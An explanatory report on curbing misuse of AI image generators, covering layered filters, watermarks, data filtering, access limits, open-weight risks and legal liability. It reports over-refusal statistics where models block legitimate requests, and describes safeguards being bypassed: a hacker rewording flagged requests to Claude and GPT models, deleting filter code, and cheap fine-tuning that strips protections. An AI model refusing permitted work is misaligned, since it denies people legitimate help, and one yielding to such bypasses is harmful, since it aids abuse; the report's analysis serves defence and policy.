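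Hany Farid, a deepfake expert at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that such bans still mattered much. He told KQED that Stable Diffusion, an open model with no safeguards, had appeared shortly after DALL·E, and that his lab had it running within an hour. His argument is weaker for people who wouldn't install software.

OpenAI continued to move from closing off inputs towards judging individual requests. For DALL·E 3, in 2023, it had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts, partly to remove the names of public figures. When it allowed pictures of adult public figures in March 2025, it applied the same safeguards to them as to people in uploaded photographs, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in Willison's *Introducing 4o image generation*.

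### Two layers of filters

That approach depends heavily on filters, and OpenAI has published detailed results for its own. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, describes three checks:

1. Safety classifiers read the request before it reaches the image model, and refuse it if it breaks policy.
2. A separate AI model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, examines the text and any uploaded pictures that go into the image model.
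3. The same safety model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

Developers call this kind of layering *defence in depth*. It aims to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails (International AI Safety Report, 2025).

To test the system, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and generated 3,112 images from them. An AI grader judged each image by the consensus of ten separate judgements and found that 685, or 22 per cent, broke policy. OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 each layer would have caught. The *prompt layer* judges the request, and the *image layer* judges the result. The published totals are enough to fill in this table:

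| | Prompt layer caught | Prompt layer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image layer caught** | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| **Image layer missed** | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| **Total** | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The image layer caught 598 of the 685 images, a recall of 87.3 per cent, and the prompt layer caught 529, or 77.2 per cent. Together they caught 658, or 96.1 per cent. Adding the prompt layer to the image layer cut the number of missed images from 87 to 27.

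Two layers are *independent* if an image that one of them misses is no harder than average for the other. Independent layers with these rates would together catch

1 − (1 − 0.873) × (1 − 0.772) ≈ 0.971

or 97.1 per cent, which would leave about 20 images instead of 27. The real system did slightly worse because its layers tended to miss the same images. The prompt layer caught 78 per cent of the images that the image layer also caught, but only 69 per cent (60 of 87) of those that the image layer missed.

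We should expect some overlap. A picture of a man in wet trousers may be cruel only because of who he is, and there may be little sign of that in either the request or the picture. But the evidence for overlap in this test is weak, because a gap this large would occur by chance in about one test in 20 even if the layers were independent.

Overlap between what the two layers catch can matter far more than it did here. With the same two recall rates, the system could have missed no images, if each layer caught everything the other missed, or as many as 87, if the prompt layer caught nothing new. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well a system works if the company publishes a recall rate for each filter but not for the combination.

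OpenAI also reports that 99.1 per cent of the images were safe or blocked. The grader found nothing wrong with 2,427 of them, 78 per cent of the total, so the filters account for only the other 21 percentage points.

The grader may have wrongly passed some images, because it is also an AI model and may miss the same kinds of harmful images as the filters. If it was wrong about one in a hundred of the 2,427 images it passed, and the filters missed those too, the number of harmful images getting through would rise from 27 to about 51.

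Recall also shows nothing about mistakes in the other direction, and OpenAI did not publish the share of harmless requests that these layers block.

### Fewer bad pictures, lower recall

ChatGPT Images 2.0 also has a *thinking mode*, which reasons about a request and can search the web before generating an image. When OpenAI ran the 3,112 prompts in this mode, so few images broke policy that OpenAI repeated the prompts to get enough violating images for a useful estimate of recall.

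| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall of the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall of both together | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Images missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Judged by recall alone, thinking mode looks much more dangerous, since its filters missed 12.5 per cent of the forbidden pictures and those in standard mode missed 3.9 per cent. But users would have seen harmful pictures at almost the same rate in both. The share of hostile prompts that end in a harmful picture on the screen is

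*leak rate* = *v* × (1 − *r*)

where *v* is the share of images that break policy and *r* is the combined recall. For standard mode this gives 0.220 × 0.039, and for thinking mode 0.067 × 0.125, both a little under 0.9 per cent.

OpenAI attributes the lower *v* to the way it trained the thinking model, which tends to turn a hostile request into a safe picture instead of drawing what the user wanted. OpenAI doesn't explain the lower recall. A likely reason is that the model had already dealt with the blatant requests, which are easiest to filter, leaving the filters with harder cases. The same filter can have very different recall depending on what reaches it, so recall figures from two products are hard to compare.

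In thinking mode, the overlap between the layers nearly disappeared. Together they caught 87.5 per cent of the images, compared with the 88.0 per cent they would have caught if they were independent.

### One per cent of what?

ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, has two image models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI ran hostile prompts through both and through Images 2.0 for comparison. Harmful images reached the screen for 1.09 per cent of the prompts with Sunburst, 1.41 per cent with Flare and 1.64 per cent with Images 2.0.

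Sunburst's rate is a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but the difference is not statistically significant and may be due to chance. The results for particular kinds of content are even less certain. For extremism, the leak rate fell from 2.56 per cent to zero, but the published percentages fit a set of 39 prompts, which would mean that Images 2.0 leaked one picture and Sunburst none.

The overall rate also hides large differences in how often the filters block pictures for different types of prompt. Sunburst produced a safe picture for only about 10 per cent of the sexual prompts, and the filters blocked nearly all the rest. It produced a safe picture for about 90 per cent of the political prompts, so a failure of the filters would matter less there. The highest leak rate, 2.86 per cent, was for requests related to violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The rate for Images 2.0 was 2.45 per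 cent, though again the difference could be chance.

A leak rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 harmful pictures for every million hostile attempts. The exact rates for Sunburst and Images 2.0 would give 10,900 and 16,400, so the improvement, if real, would prevent 5,500 pictures per million attempts. How long a million attempts takes depends on how many users there are and how many of them want to hurt someone. In September 2022, DALL·E users made about two million images a day. If one in a thousand of those had been a hostile attempt (a made-up rate), a million attempts would have taken about 500 days.

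Real hostile attempts may also leak at a different rate from the one measured in a test, because abusers would write different prompts from the testers'. Images 2.0 had a leak rate of 0.87 per cent in its standard mode in the April test, but 1.64 per cent, nearly twice as high, in the September comparison. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The most likely cause is a different set of prompts, although the model's settings or the grader may also have changed.

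Such rates depend strongly on the mix of prompts. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) gave the same unfiltered image models 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 hostile ones. About 1 per cent of the ordinary prompts led to an unsafe picture, compared with 18 to 29 per cent of the hostile ones, depending on the model. A company could therefore report almost any rate in between by changing the proportions.

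Figures from real use have the opposite weakness. In May 2022, when DALL·E 2 users had made over three million images, Jang reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flags, so fewer than one in 6,000 of those images was a confirmed violation. This rate suggests that an average picture from a trusted user was unlikely to break the rules, but it leaves out violations that the detection system missed. It also doesn't measure how often attempts to make forbidden pictures succeeded, because nobody counted the attempts.

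Determined users still get past filters. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, records vulnerabilities in every system the institute has tested, and the *International AI Safety Report* puts skilled attackers' success rate at about 50% when they get ten attempts.

### Friction

An imperfect filter is more useful when repeat attempts are charged for, slow or limited in number. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50 per cent at 69 attempts. Somebody with free, instant and unlimited attempts could make 69 in an evening.

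DALL·E's 2022 prices illustrate how a modest charge affects this calculation. Under the pricing OpenAI announced that July, users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each request used one credit. At about 13 cents each, 69 attempts would cost $9. After the first month, a user who didn't pay would need nearly five months of free credits to make that many attempts.

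OpenAI also deactivated accounts after reviewers confirmed a violation. Suppose each hostile attempt has a 1 per cent chance of producing the picture and a 10 per cent chance of getting the user's account deactivated. The user then gets the picture before losing the account only one time in 11. The 10 per cent is invented, and people can open new accounts, but the example shows why a filter that occasionally fails may be adequate when the operator watches for repeated attempts but poor otherwise.

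None of this would stop a man who wants a fake picture badly enough to pay $9 for it, just as X's paywall did not stop its subscribers. But friction can deter casual misuse with little burden on legitimate users if a company places it just before the harmful step. The social network could keep its editor free and quick for private use, but hold any edited picture of another member for a day before posting it, while that member decides whether to allow it. The delay would also give an angry user time to reconsider, but the consent check would work only if the person in the picture has an account.

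### Marking what comes out

Companies mark AI-generated pictures so that people can later find out where the pictures came from. OpenAI combines two marking methods that fail in different ways.

*C2PA metadata* is a record attached to the image file, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains the standard. It can show which product made the image, when, and how somebody edited it, and a cryptographic signature lets software confirm who issued the record. But the record is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that it may be lost when someone uploads the image, changes its format, resizes it or takes a screenshot.

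*SynthID*, developed by Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the picture itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program called an encoder adds the watermark after a model has finished the picture, and a matching decoder looks for it later. The encoder works with any image generator because it doesn't depend on how the picture was made. By October 2025, Google had used SynthID on more than ten billion images and video frames.

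A watermark should be invisible, survive ordinary changes such as compression, and carry enough information to be useful. Designers have to balance these three aims. The last two would be easy if the mark could be visible, since a large printed stamp survives almost anything. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they try to make removing or forging the mark difficult and expensive.

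Decoders also sometimes detect a watermark that isn't there, which becomes a problem at scale. When Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking methods, they set each one to make this mistake on one unmarked picture in a thousand. At that rate, a social network that checked a million genuine photographs would wrongly label about 1,000 of them as AI-generated.

In May 2026, OpenAI began adding a SynthID watermark to its images, which already carried metadata, and previewed a public tool that checks for both. It extended the watermark and the tool to audio in July. If the tool finds neither a watermark nor metadata in an image, the result is inconclusive, because the image may have lost them.

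Even a positive result doesn't identify the bully. In a sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, the metadata identifies OpenAI as the issuer, names the image model and gives the time of creation to the second. It doesn't show who typed the request or whether the person in the picture agreed to it. Such a record might still help a school or the police ask OpenAI the right question.

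Marks are much more useful against deception than against humiliation. A journalist who receives a photograph of a politician in handcuffs can check it for a mark before publishing, but a mark does little for a boy whose classmates already know that the picture of him is fake. Farid made a related point about suing the makers of deepfakes, telling KQED that by the time a court acts, the pictures are online and the harm is done.

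A mark could prevent some harm if other companies acted on it. Gowal and colleagues expect websites to run decoders on most of the content people share. A social network that did so could hold back marked pictures of real people for review. But the network would have to choose to do this, and on X, the company that hosted the pictures also ran the chatbot that made them.

Farid sees more promise in applying C2PA to genuine photographs, so that a camera records when and where it took a picture. This would help counter what Farid calls the *liar's dividend*, the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake.

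### Taking the ability out of the model

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning to make harmful pictures. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2 by removing violent and sexual images from its training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that staff defined each category, collected a few hundred examples that fitted it and a few hundred that didn't, and trained a classifier on them. People then labelled cases that were difficult for the classifier, and OpenAI retrained it and ran it on hundreds of millions of captioned images.

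OpenAI deliberately set the classifier to remove too much, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The classifier removed about 5 per cent of the data, and most of those pictures broke no rule.

The filter also removed images of women more often than images of men. The frequency of the word "woman" in the captions fell by 14 per cent, and that of "man" by 6 per cent. A smaller model trained on filtered data produced almost nothing but men for the prompt "a ceo". OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased too. It corrected most of the imbalance by giving extra weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filter had made scarce. If a picture was four times as likely to come from the unfiltered data as from the filtered data, it counted four times.

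OpenAI found that filtering reduced explicit output but didn't publish figures. Friedrich and colleagues measured the effect by training the same image model several times, changing only the data. In a test where nine prompts in ten were hostile, 26.4 per cent of the model's pictures were unsafe when 9.6 per cent of its training images were unsafe. When the researchers removed every training image that their classifier had flagged, 16.6 per cent of the pictures were still unsafe. Filtering didn't measurably reduce the quality of the pictures.

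They then checked whether the classifier had missed too many unsafe images. They removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, and the trained model still produced unsafe pictures 13.6 per cent of the time. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model can build unsafe pictures out of safe parts. For instance, a model that has seen office portraits and holiday snaps can generate a picture of a colleague in a bikini, even though neither kind of photograph is unsafe by itself.

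Filtering worked best for nudity and sexual content, which depend on a model having learned what something looks like. It made no clear difference to the category covering hate, humiliation and harassment, where the harm comes mostly from the situation. These results come from four AI classifiers, which disagreed by a factor of about two over how many pictures were unsafe, but all found fewer unsafe pictures from the model with the cleanest data.

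Developers usually train an image model further after this stage to make its pictures more attractive. When Friedrich and colleagues did this using only images that all four classifiers had labelled safe, the cleanest model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent. Models with unsafe training data also got worse, so filtering still gave an advantage, but a smaller one. The researchers think the most likely cause is that the extra training made the model more capable and its images more realistic in general, including in areas where nobody had trained it. A developer who tests a model before this last stage will therefore underestimate what it can produce.

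## Limiting access, and models that anyone can download

A company can also leave a product unchanged and limit who may use it. The social network could open its photo editor to 500 volunteers, then to members who have proved who they are, and only later to everyone. These limits differ mainly in which people they stop from misusing the product.

*Staged release* opens a product to larger and larger groups. The public eventually gets access, but the number of potential misusers stays small while the company learns what goes wrong. In a 2022 essay on DALL·E 2, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew note that OpenAI at first made people give an email address, explain why they wanted access, and wait. The wait deters people acting on sudden anger, but anyone willing to lie can get past the request for an explanation.

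A company can go further and admit only *vetted partners*, as OpenAI did with custom voices. This keeps out opportunists and most criminals, but also a speech therapist who works alone and may have as good a reason as a hospital to clone a patient's voice.

*Identity checks* deter people who would suffer if someone traced the misuse to them, such as a pupil or a former partner. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggest that AI companies adopt "Know Your Customer" checks and screen users against lists of known scammers. A fraud ring can buy stolen documents, so these checks do less to stop organised crime. They also shut out some people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a woman hiding from a violent husband.

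*Paid tiers* have some of the same effect, since a card payment leaves a trail, but X's subscribers kept using Grok after the paywall. *Rate limits* hinder people who need many outputs. With a limit of 20 messages a day, a fraudster who wanted 10,000 phishing emails would need 500 days or 500 accounts, but the limit wouldn't affect a bully who wanted one humiliating picture. *Account suspension* works against repeat offenders. A fifth of the abusive Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came from nine accounts, so suspending those accounts early might have prevented many of the cases, unless their owners opened new ones.

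Knowing who the user is matters most when harmful and harmless requests look alike. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to help break into at least 14 companies. The hacker presented the work as an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. A better filter might not have helped, because real security testers make the same requests. He would have found it much harder to prove that he worked for a security firm or that the companies had agreed to a test.

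### The misuse-use tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell point out that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, and they call this the *misuse-use tradeoff*. They divide misuse into stages: someone obtains the necessary capabilities and misuses them, the result harms someone, and other people respond. Restrictions on capabilities apply at the first stage, before anyone knows what the user will do with the result. A request for a persuasive email, for example, can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. A moderator who removes a posted picture, or a court that punishes the person who posted it, has far more information.

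Restrictions also tend to block more harmless requests than hostile ones, because hostile requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is hostile, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of hostile requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million requests, it will block 950 hostile ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

Anderljung and Hazell still think restricting a capability is sometimes justified. The case is stronger when later measures don't work well enough, when the potential harm is great, or when the restriction can target misuse. Fake sexual pictures meet the first condition, since deleting a picture doesn't help much once the whole school has seen it. An app that only undresses people in pictures does more harm than good, so a restriction that makes it useless is welcome.

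A company can identify abusers more accurately by judging users on their behaviour over many requests. With the same invented filter, a harmless user who makes 20 requests has an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of three or more. An abuser who makes 20 hostile requests will almost certainly be blocked at least three times. The company could therefore investigate accounts after the third block and trouble very few harmless users.

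This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, but in practice they cluster. A reconstructive surgeon who uses an image generator to show patients their likely results may trigger the filter every day. Such users need a way to apply for an exemption. Anderljung and Hazell propose something similar for drug-discovery models, which could show highly toxic compounds only to approved researchers.

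### A ban and a consent check compared

Anderljung and Hazell express the tradeoff as the product of two ratios:

- *Value Ratio* = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- *Targetedness Ratio* = (share of misuses affected ÷ share of uses affected) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

(Their prose defines the second ratio as the inverse of the one in their equation, but only the equation's version gives a sensible product.) Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm a restriction prevents divided by the value it destroys. A result above 1 means the restriction does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it.

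Suppose that people use a photo editor for a million harmless edits of people a month, each worth one unit to the user, and for 10,000 abusive ones, each doing 20 units of harm. The Value Ratio is 0.01 × 20, or 0.2. The company could ban all edits of people, or it could require the person in the photograph to approve the edit. The consent check would stop 80 per cent of the abusive edits, because some abusers would fake the approval. It would also stop 5 per cent of the harmless ones, such as restorations of a dead grandfather's portrait. Under either rule, 30 per cent of the people who were stopped would make the same edit elsewhere. **All of these numbers are invented.**

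| | Ban on editing people | Consent check |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive edits stopped | 100% | 80% |
| Harmless edits stopped | 100% | 5% |
| Targetedness Ratio | 1 | 16 |
| Product of the two ratios | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Harm prevented | 140,000 | 112,000 |
| Value lost | 700,000 | 35,000 |
| **Net benefit** | **−560,000** | **+77,000** |

The ban prevents somewhat more harm than the consent check but gives up 20 times as much value. This comparison leaves out the delay that the check imposes on the 950,000 harmless edits that pass. If the delay reduced their value by 5 per cent, the check's net benefit would fall from 77,000 to 29,500, and at a little over 8 per cent it would disappear.

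A product above 1 shows only that a restriction is better than no restriction. A tick-box that stopped 10 per cent of the abuse and 1 per cent of the harmless edits would have a product of 2, but it would prevent only 14,000 of the 200,000 units of harm.

Ignoring the delay, the ban would be better than the consent check only if an average abusive edit did at least 475 times as much harm as a harmless edit did good. A fake nude of a 13-year-old could plausibly do that much harm, but putting a silly hat on a politician probably wouldn't. A company might therefore ban the worst category and use a consent check for the rest. Similarly, in March 2025 OpenAI barred edits to photographs of children while allowing edits to photographs of adults.

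Some people will object to any weighing of total benefits against total harms, because enough improved holiday photographs could then outweigh one person's humiliation. A company that finds this unacceptable should first set a limit on the harm, then look for the least burdensome way to meet it.

### Harmless requests that systems refuse

Satire often depends on showing real people without their consent, so a consent check would block such satire. Anderljung and Hazell report that DALL·E 2 refused to draw "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat". Journalists and researchers who test safeguards send the same requests that abusers send, as Reuters reporters did with Grok, and automatic suspension would lock them out. Artists may want violence or nudity for reasons that a filter can't detect. A ban on voice cloning removes the technology's whole benefit for a patient who has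 lost her speech.

Researchers call the rejection of harmless requests *over-refusal*. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested image generators on 1,800 prompts that looked risky but were harmless, such as a request to illustrate a tutorial on blowing things up in the game Minecraft. Of the prompts that involved private individuals, the version of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 88 per cent, Google's Imagen 3 refused 36 per cent and the open-weight Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused none. Through its API, DALL·E 3 refused only 7.5 per cent, so most of the refusals in ChatGPT came from the product around the model.

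These rates greatly overstate what ordinary users experience, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model had tended to refuse. The comparison between products is more informative. Products that more often responded safely to harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The image generators in that test are now old, but over-refusal persists in newer language models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research, and three of them refused more than half of the requests that the researchers had written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused legitimate requests more often than borderline ones (57.9 per cent compared with 51.9 per cent).

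Some over-refusal would be easy to remove for vetted users, such as a hospital or newspaper, because it comes from a separate classifier that a company can switch off without retraining the model. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 from answering 17.4 per cent of the prompts in a difficult over-refusal test, and the model itself refused a further 6.2 per cent. The classifier therefore accounted for almost three quarters of the refusals.

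### When the user controls the filters

None of these access limits works on an open-weight model once somebody has downloaded it. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, developers also permanently give up the ability to monitor how people use the model, ban anyone, repair a safeguard or withdraw copies already in circulation.

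Many people want open weights for this same independence from the developer. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company. A small business can adapt it and needn't worry that the developer will change or discontinue it. Researchers can examine its internal workings, which some safety research requires. A reader commenting on Casper and colleagues' essay added that free software serves artists who can't afford paid services.

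The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users who download a model lack the skill or the incentive to misuse it or remove its safeguards, and that the main concern is highly motivated people.

### Models made to depict real people

The best-known count of altered models comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute. The researchers searched Civitai, a website where people share image models, for models their creators had tagged "Celebrity". As of December 2024, they found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. The first had appeared in November 2022.

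Four in five were *LoRAs*, small add-on files that teach an existing image model a new subject. Training a LoRA adjusts a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. According to online guides, 20 pictures of a person and about 15 minutes were enough, although training required a powerful graphics card.

The researchers also examined 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and a larger site, Hugging Face. They judged from names and descriptions that about 2,080 were meant to depict real people, and 96 per cent of these depicted women. Some of the people on Civitai weren't famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

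A few users uploaded many of the models. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 users. One had uploaded 975, while about half had uploaded only one. Banning the most active users could slow the supply of new models, but not the spread of existing ones.

Hawkins and colleagues counted models and downloads, which don't measure how much abuse occurred. For ethical reasons, they made no images with the models, and a download might lead to no images or to thousands. Only 0.2 per cent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "nude", though 14.5 per cent were tagged "sexy". Creators had a reason to avoid explicit tags, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its site but didn't clearly prohibit models that could make them if the example images were decent. Hugging Face required the consent of the people depicted, yet it hosted almost 200 such models.

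Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied 23,947 image models on eight sites. Each model's description openly advertised something that the sites' rules restrict, from sexual images to copyrighted characters. About 12 per cent of the models were still available after the original site had banned them. Some were on an archive site that keeps copies of models from Civitai and elsewhere. Of the copies in the study that the archive added in April 2025, almost four fifths arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Only 935 models advertised the likeness of a real person, but Wang and colleagues searched by keyword, so they would have missed many models labelled only with a name. The low count therefore doesn't show that such models had become rare since the Oxford study.

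In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people, posted on one board of the forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. Two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Wan, had produced about 42 per cent of the fully synthetic images and two thirds of the videos, respectively. About 56 per cent of the items showed people who were not celebrities. Newer tools can work from a single photograph, so people without dozens of pictures online can now be targeted too.

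### Building limits into the weights

Developers have tried to make safeguards that are hard to remove once someone has downloaded a model. The main approach is *tamper-resistant* training, which is meant to set the model's parameters so that removing a safeguard takes nearly as much work as training the model again. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes one such method, TAR, as promising, but the field as early-stage and technically demanding.

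Defenses against hostile training have been weak so far. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that some models withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but that this much training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The paper identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile training before release.

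*Unlearning*, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, has similar problems. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning techniques have tended to hide knowledge instead of deleting it, and researchers have reversed the effects of leading methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even if the knowledge were gone, a user could paste it into a prompt.

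People can also get around the filtering of a model's original training data. Wan's developers said they had filtered out inappropriate content, but Cui and colleagues note that people can train the model further to produce it.

Tamper resistance also has to meet a much higher standard than a filter on a website. If removing a safeguard took $10,000 and a month of expert work, nearly everyone would give up, but one person who didn't could post the result for everyone else. The money and time needed by the most efficient successful attacker therefore matter more than what a typical user would need. Websites that host models could restore some of the protection by refusing altered copies, although the archive shows how quickly copies reappear.

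### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Withholding a model may seem to sacrifice its benefits for nothing if others will soon release a similar one. Casper and colleagues' account of DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion can be a good test of this argument, because the second model followed the first so quickly.

OpenAI published its paper on DALL·E 2 on 13 April 2022. It kept the weights private, restricted access to the product and added filters. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case in which anyone had used it to make particularly offensive pictures. Stability AI, a start-up that acknowledged DALL·E 2 as a main inspiration, then built Stable Diffusion. It planned to give the weights to approved applicants on 22 August, but a leak made them freely available a few days earlier, less than five months after OpenAI's paper. People were soon using the model and altered versions of it to make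 pornography.

The episode partly supports the argument. OpenAI's limits could not protect people from anyone willing to install Stable Diffusion. But OpenAI had published a paper that, Casper and colleagues argue, proved such a model was possible and explained much of how to build one, which made a copy easier to fund and develop. By their reasoning, a company that publishes its methods undoes its own access limits. The case is therefore poor evidence about what happens when a developer also keeps its methods secret.

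A reader of the essay objected that if OpenAI hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. Casper and colleagues replied that such image generators were probably inevitable, but "not this soon". Nobody can know what would have happened in 2022 without OpenAI's paper, so the length of any delay is a guess. Even a short delay can matter. If an open model would lead to 2,000 abusive pictures a month (an invented figure), holding it back for five months would prevent 10,000 pictures and might spare 10,000 people, even if an identical model appeared in the sixth month.

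Writing about hacking tools, Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to spend their effort on stronger defences instead. But defences take time to build, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

That gap is now a matter of months:

- For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for early 2026.
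- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.
- For cyberattacks, AISI measured four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave the figure in that title for October.

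Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private tests. All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that the public can use, so open models are probably even further behind the strongest systems inside the laboratories.

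Most people must wait longer, because the best open models need more computing power than a home computer has. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading systems within a year. Keeping the weights closed might therefore delay access to a new ability by a few months for a well-equipped criminal and by up to a year for someone with a gaming computer. It doesn't stop or delay either of them from making fake sexual pictures, because adequate models have been free since 2022.

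Access limits still have some use even though free software is available. Stable Diffusion had been out for more than three years by the time X users began using Grok to undress people in pictures. The 4chan items that Cui and colleagues counted average about 590 a day, while CCDH's estimate for Grok during its surge works out to about 270,000 a day, more than 450 times as many. The comparison is uneven, because it sets one board of one forum against an entire social network, and because the forum's material was explicit while most of Grok's pictures showed swimwear or underwear. But a gap that large is hard to explain unless most of Grok's users would never have installed an image model.

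Most people who requested pictures on the forum couldn't make their own, although the software was free and guides were available. They posted a photograph and waited for one of a small group of skilled users, whom they called "wizards", to make the picture for them. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found a similar division of labour on Civitai, where most of the paid requests it examined were for LoRAs. If a product does the same job for anyone who types a sentence, people no longer need a skilled user's help.

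It is not known how many of Grok's users moved to open models after X restricted it. X could compare accounts that lost access with those that kept it to see which ones went on to post abusive pictures made elsewhere.

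## When a maker is answerable for what a system enables

Companies lose money or customers when they leave out a feature, filter requests or check consent. Some will take these steps anyway, but others will do so only if a regulator or a court can make them pay for what their customers do. Legislators and courts therefore have to decide how far a maker is responsible for uses that it made easy but didn't intend.

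### Three legal ideas

The EU's AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider has in mind, as shown in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. Because the provider writes the documents, it largely chooses the intended purpose, but it doesn't have the same control over which misuse is foreseeable. For example, a company that sells a photo editor for holiday snaps can still foresee that bullies will misuse it, even if the brochure never mentions them.

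Under US consumer law, a company can be liable for deception it enables, even if it deceives no one itself. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and in a 1963 case involving the Waltham Watch Company, a federal appeals court applied it to companies that give others "the means by which they may mislead the public". Lawyers call this theory *means and instrumentalities*.

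The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes duties before anyone gets hurt. A service on which users share material must assess the risk of illegal content, and reassess it before making a significant change to its design or operation. A social network could therefore break the law by adding an edit button without first reassessing the risk, even if the button used an old model. This requirement is close to the audit of new affordances that Sharkey and colleagues proposed, though it covers only significant changes.

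### The Rytr case

Rytr sells an AI writing tool by subscription, and one of its features wrote customer reviews. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a complaint against the company. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it was one of five cases in an FTC sweep called "Operation AI Comply".

The FTC alleged that Rytr had supplied the means of deception, and that it was unfair to offer a service that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for their accuracy. The FTC noted that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled without admitting liability, and in December 2024 the FTC issued an order restricting what the company could sell.

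Accounts of that order differ on what it banned. The law firm Parker Poe (2025) describes a ban on any AI product "capable of" generating reviews, which would cover almost every writing tool. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes a narrower ban, on services dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Under the narrower wording, Rytr could apparently have kept a general text box and let subscribers type a request for a review. In Davis's terms, its product would still have allowed reviews but no longer encouraged them.

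The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025. It reasoned that regulators and courts had recognised means and instrumentalities in at least three situations, and that the complaint fitted none of them:

- *The supplier provides deceptive marketing material.* Rytr had written none itself, and the complaint didn't identify a single false review that anyone had used.
- *The product is inherently deceptive.* Rytr's feature had an honest use, which was to draft a review for a customer to edit.
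- *The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a buyer will use the product to break the law.* The complaint mentioned heavy users but didn't allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that they were using the reviews illegally.

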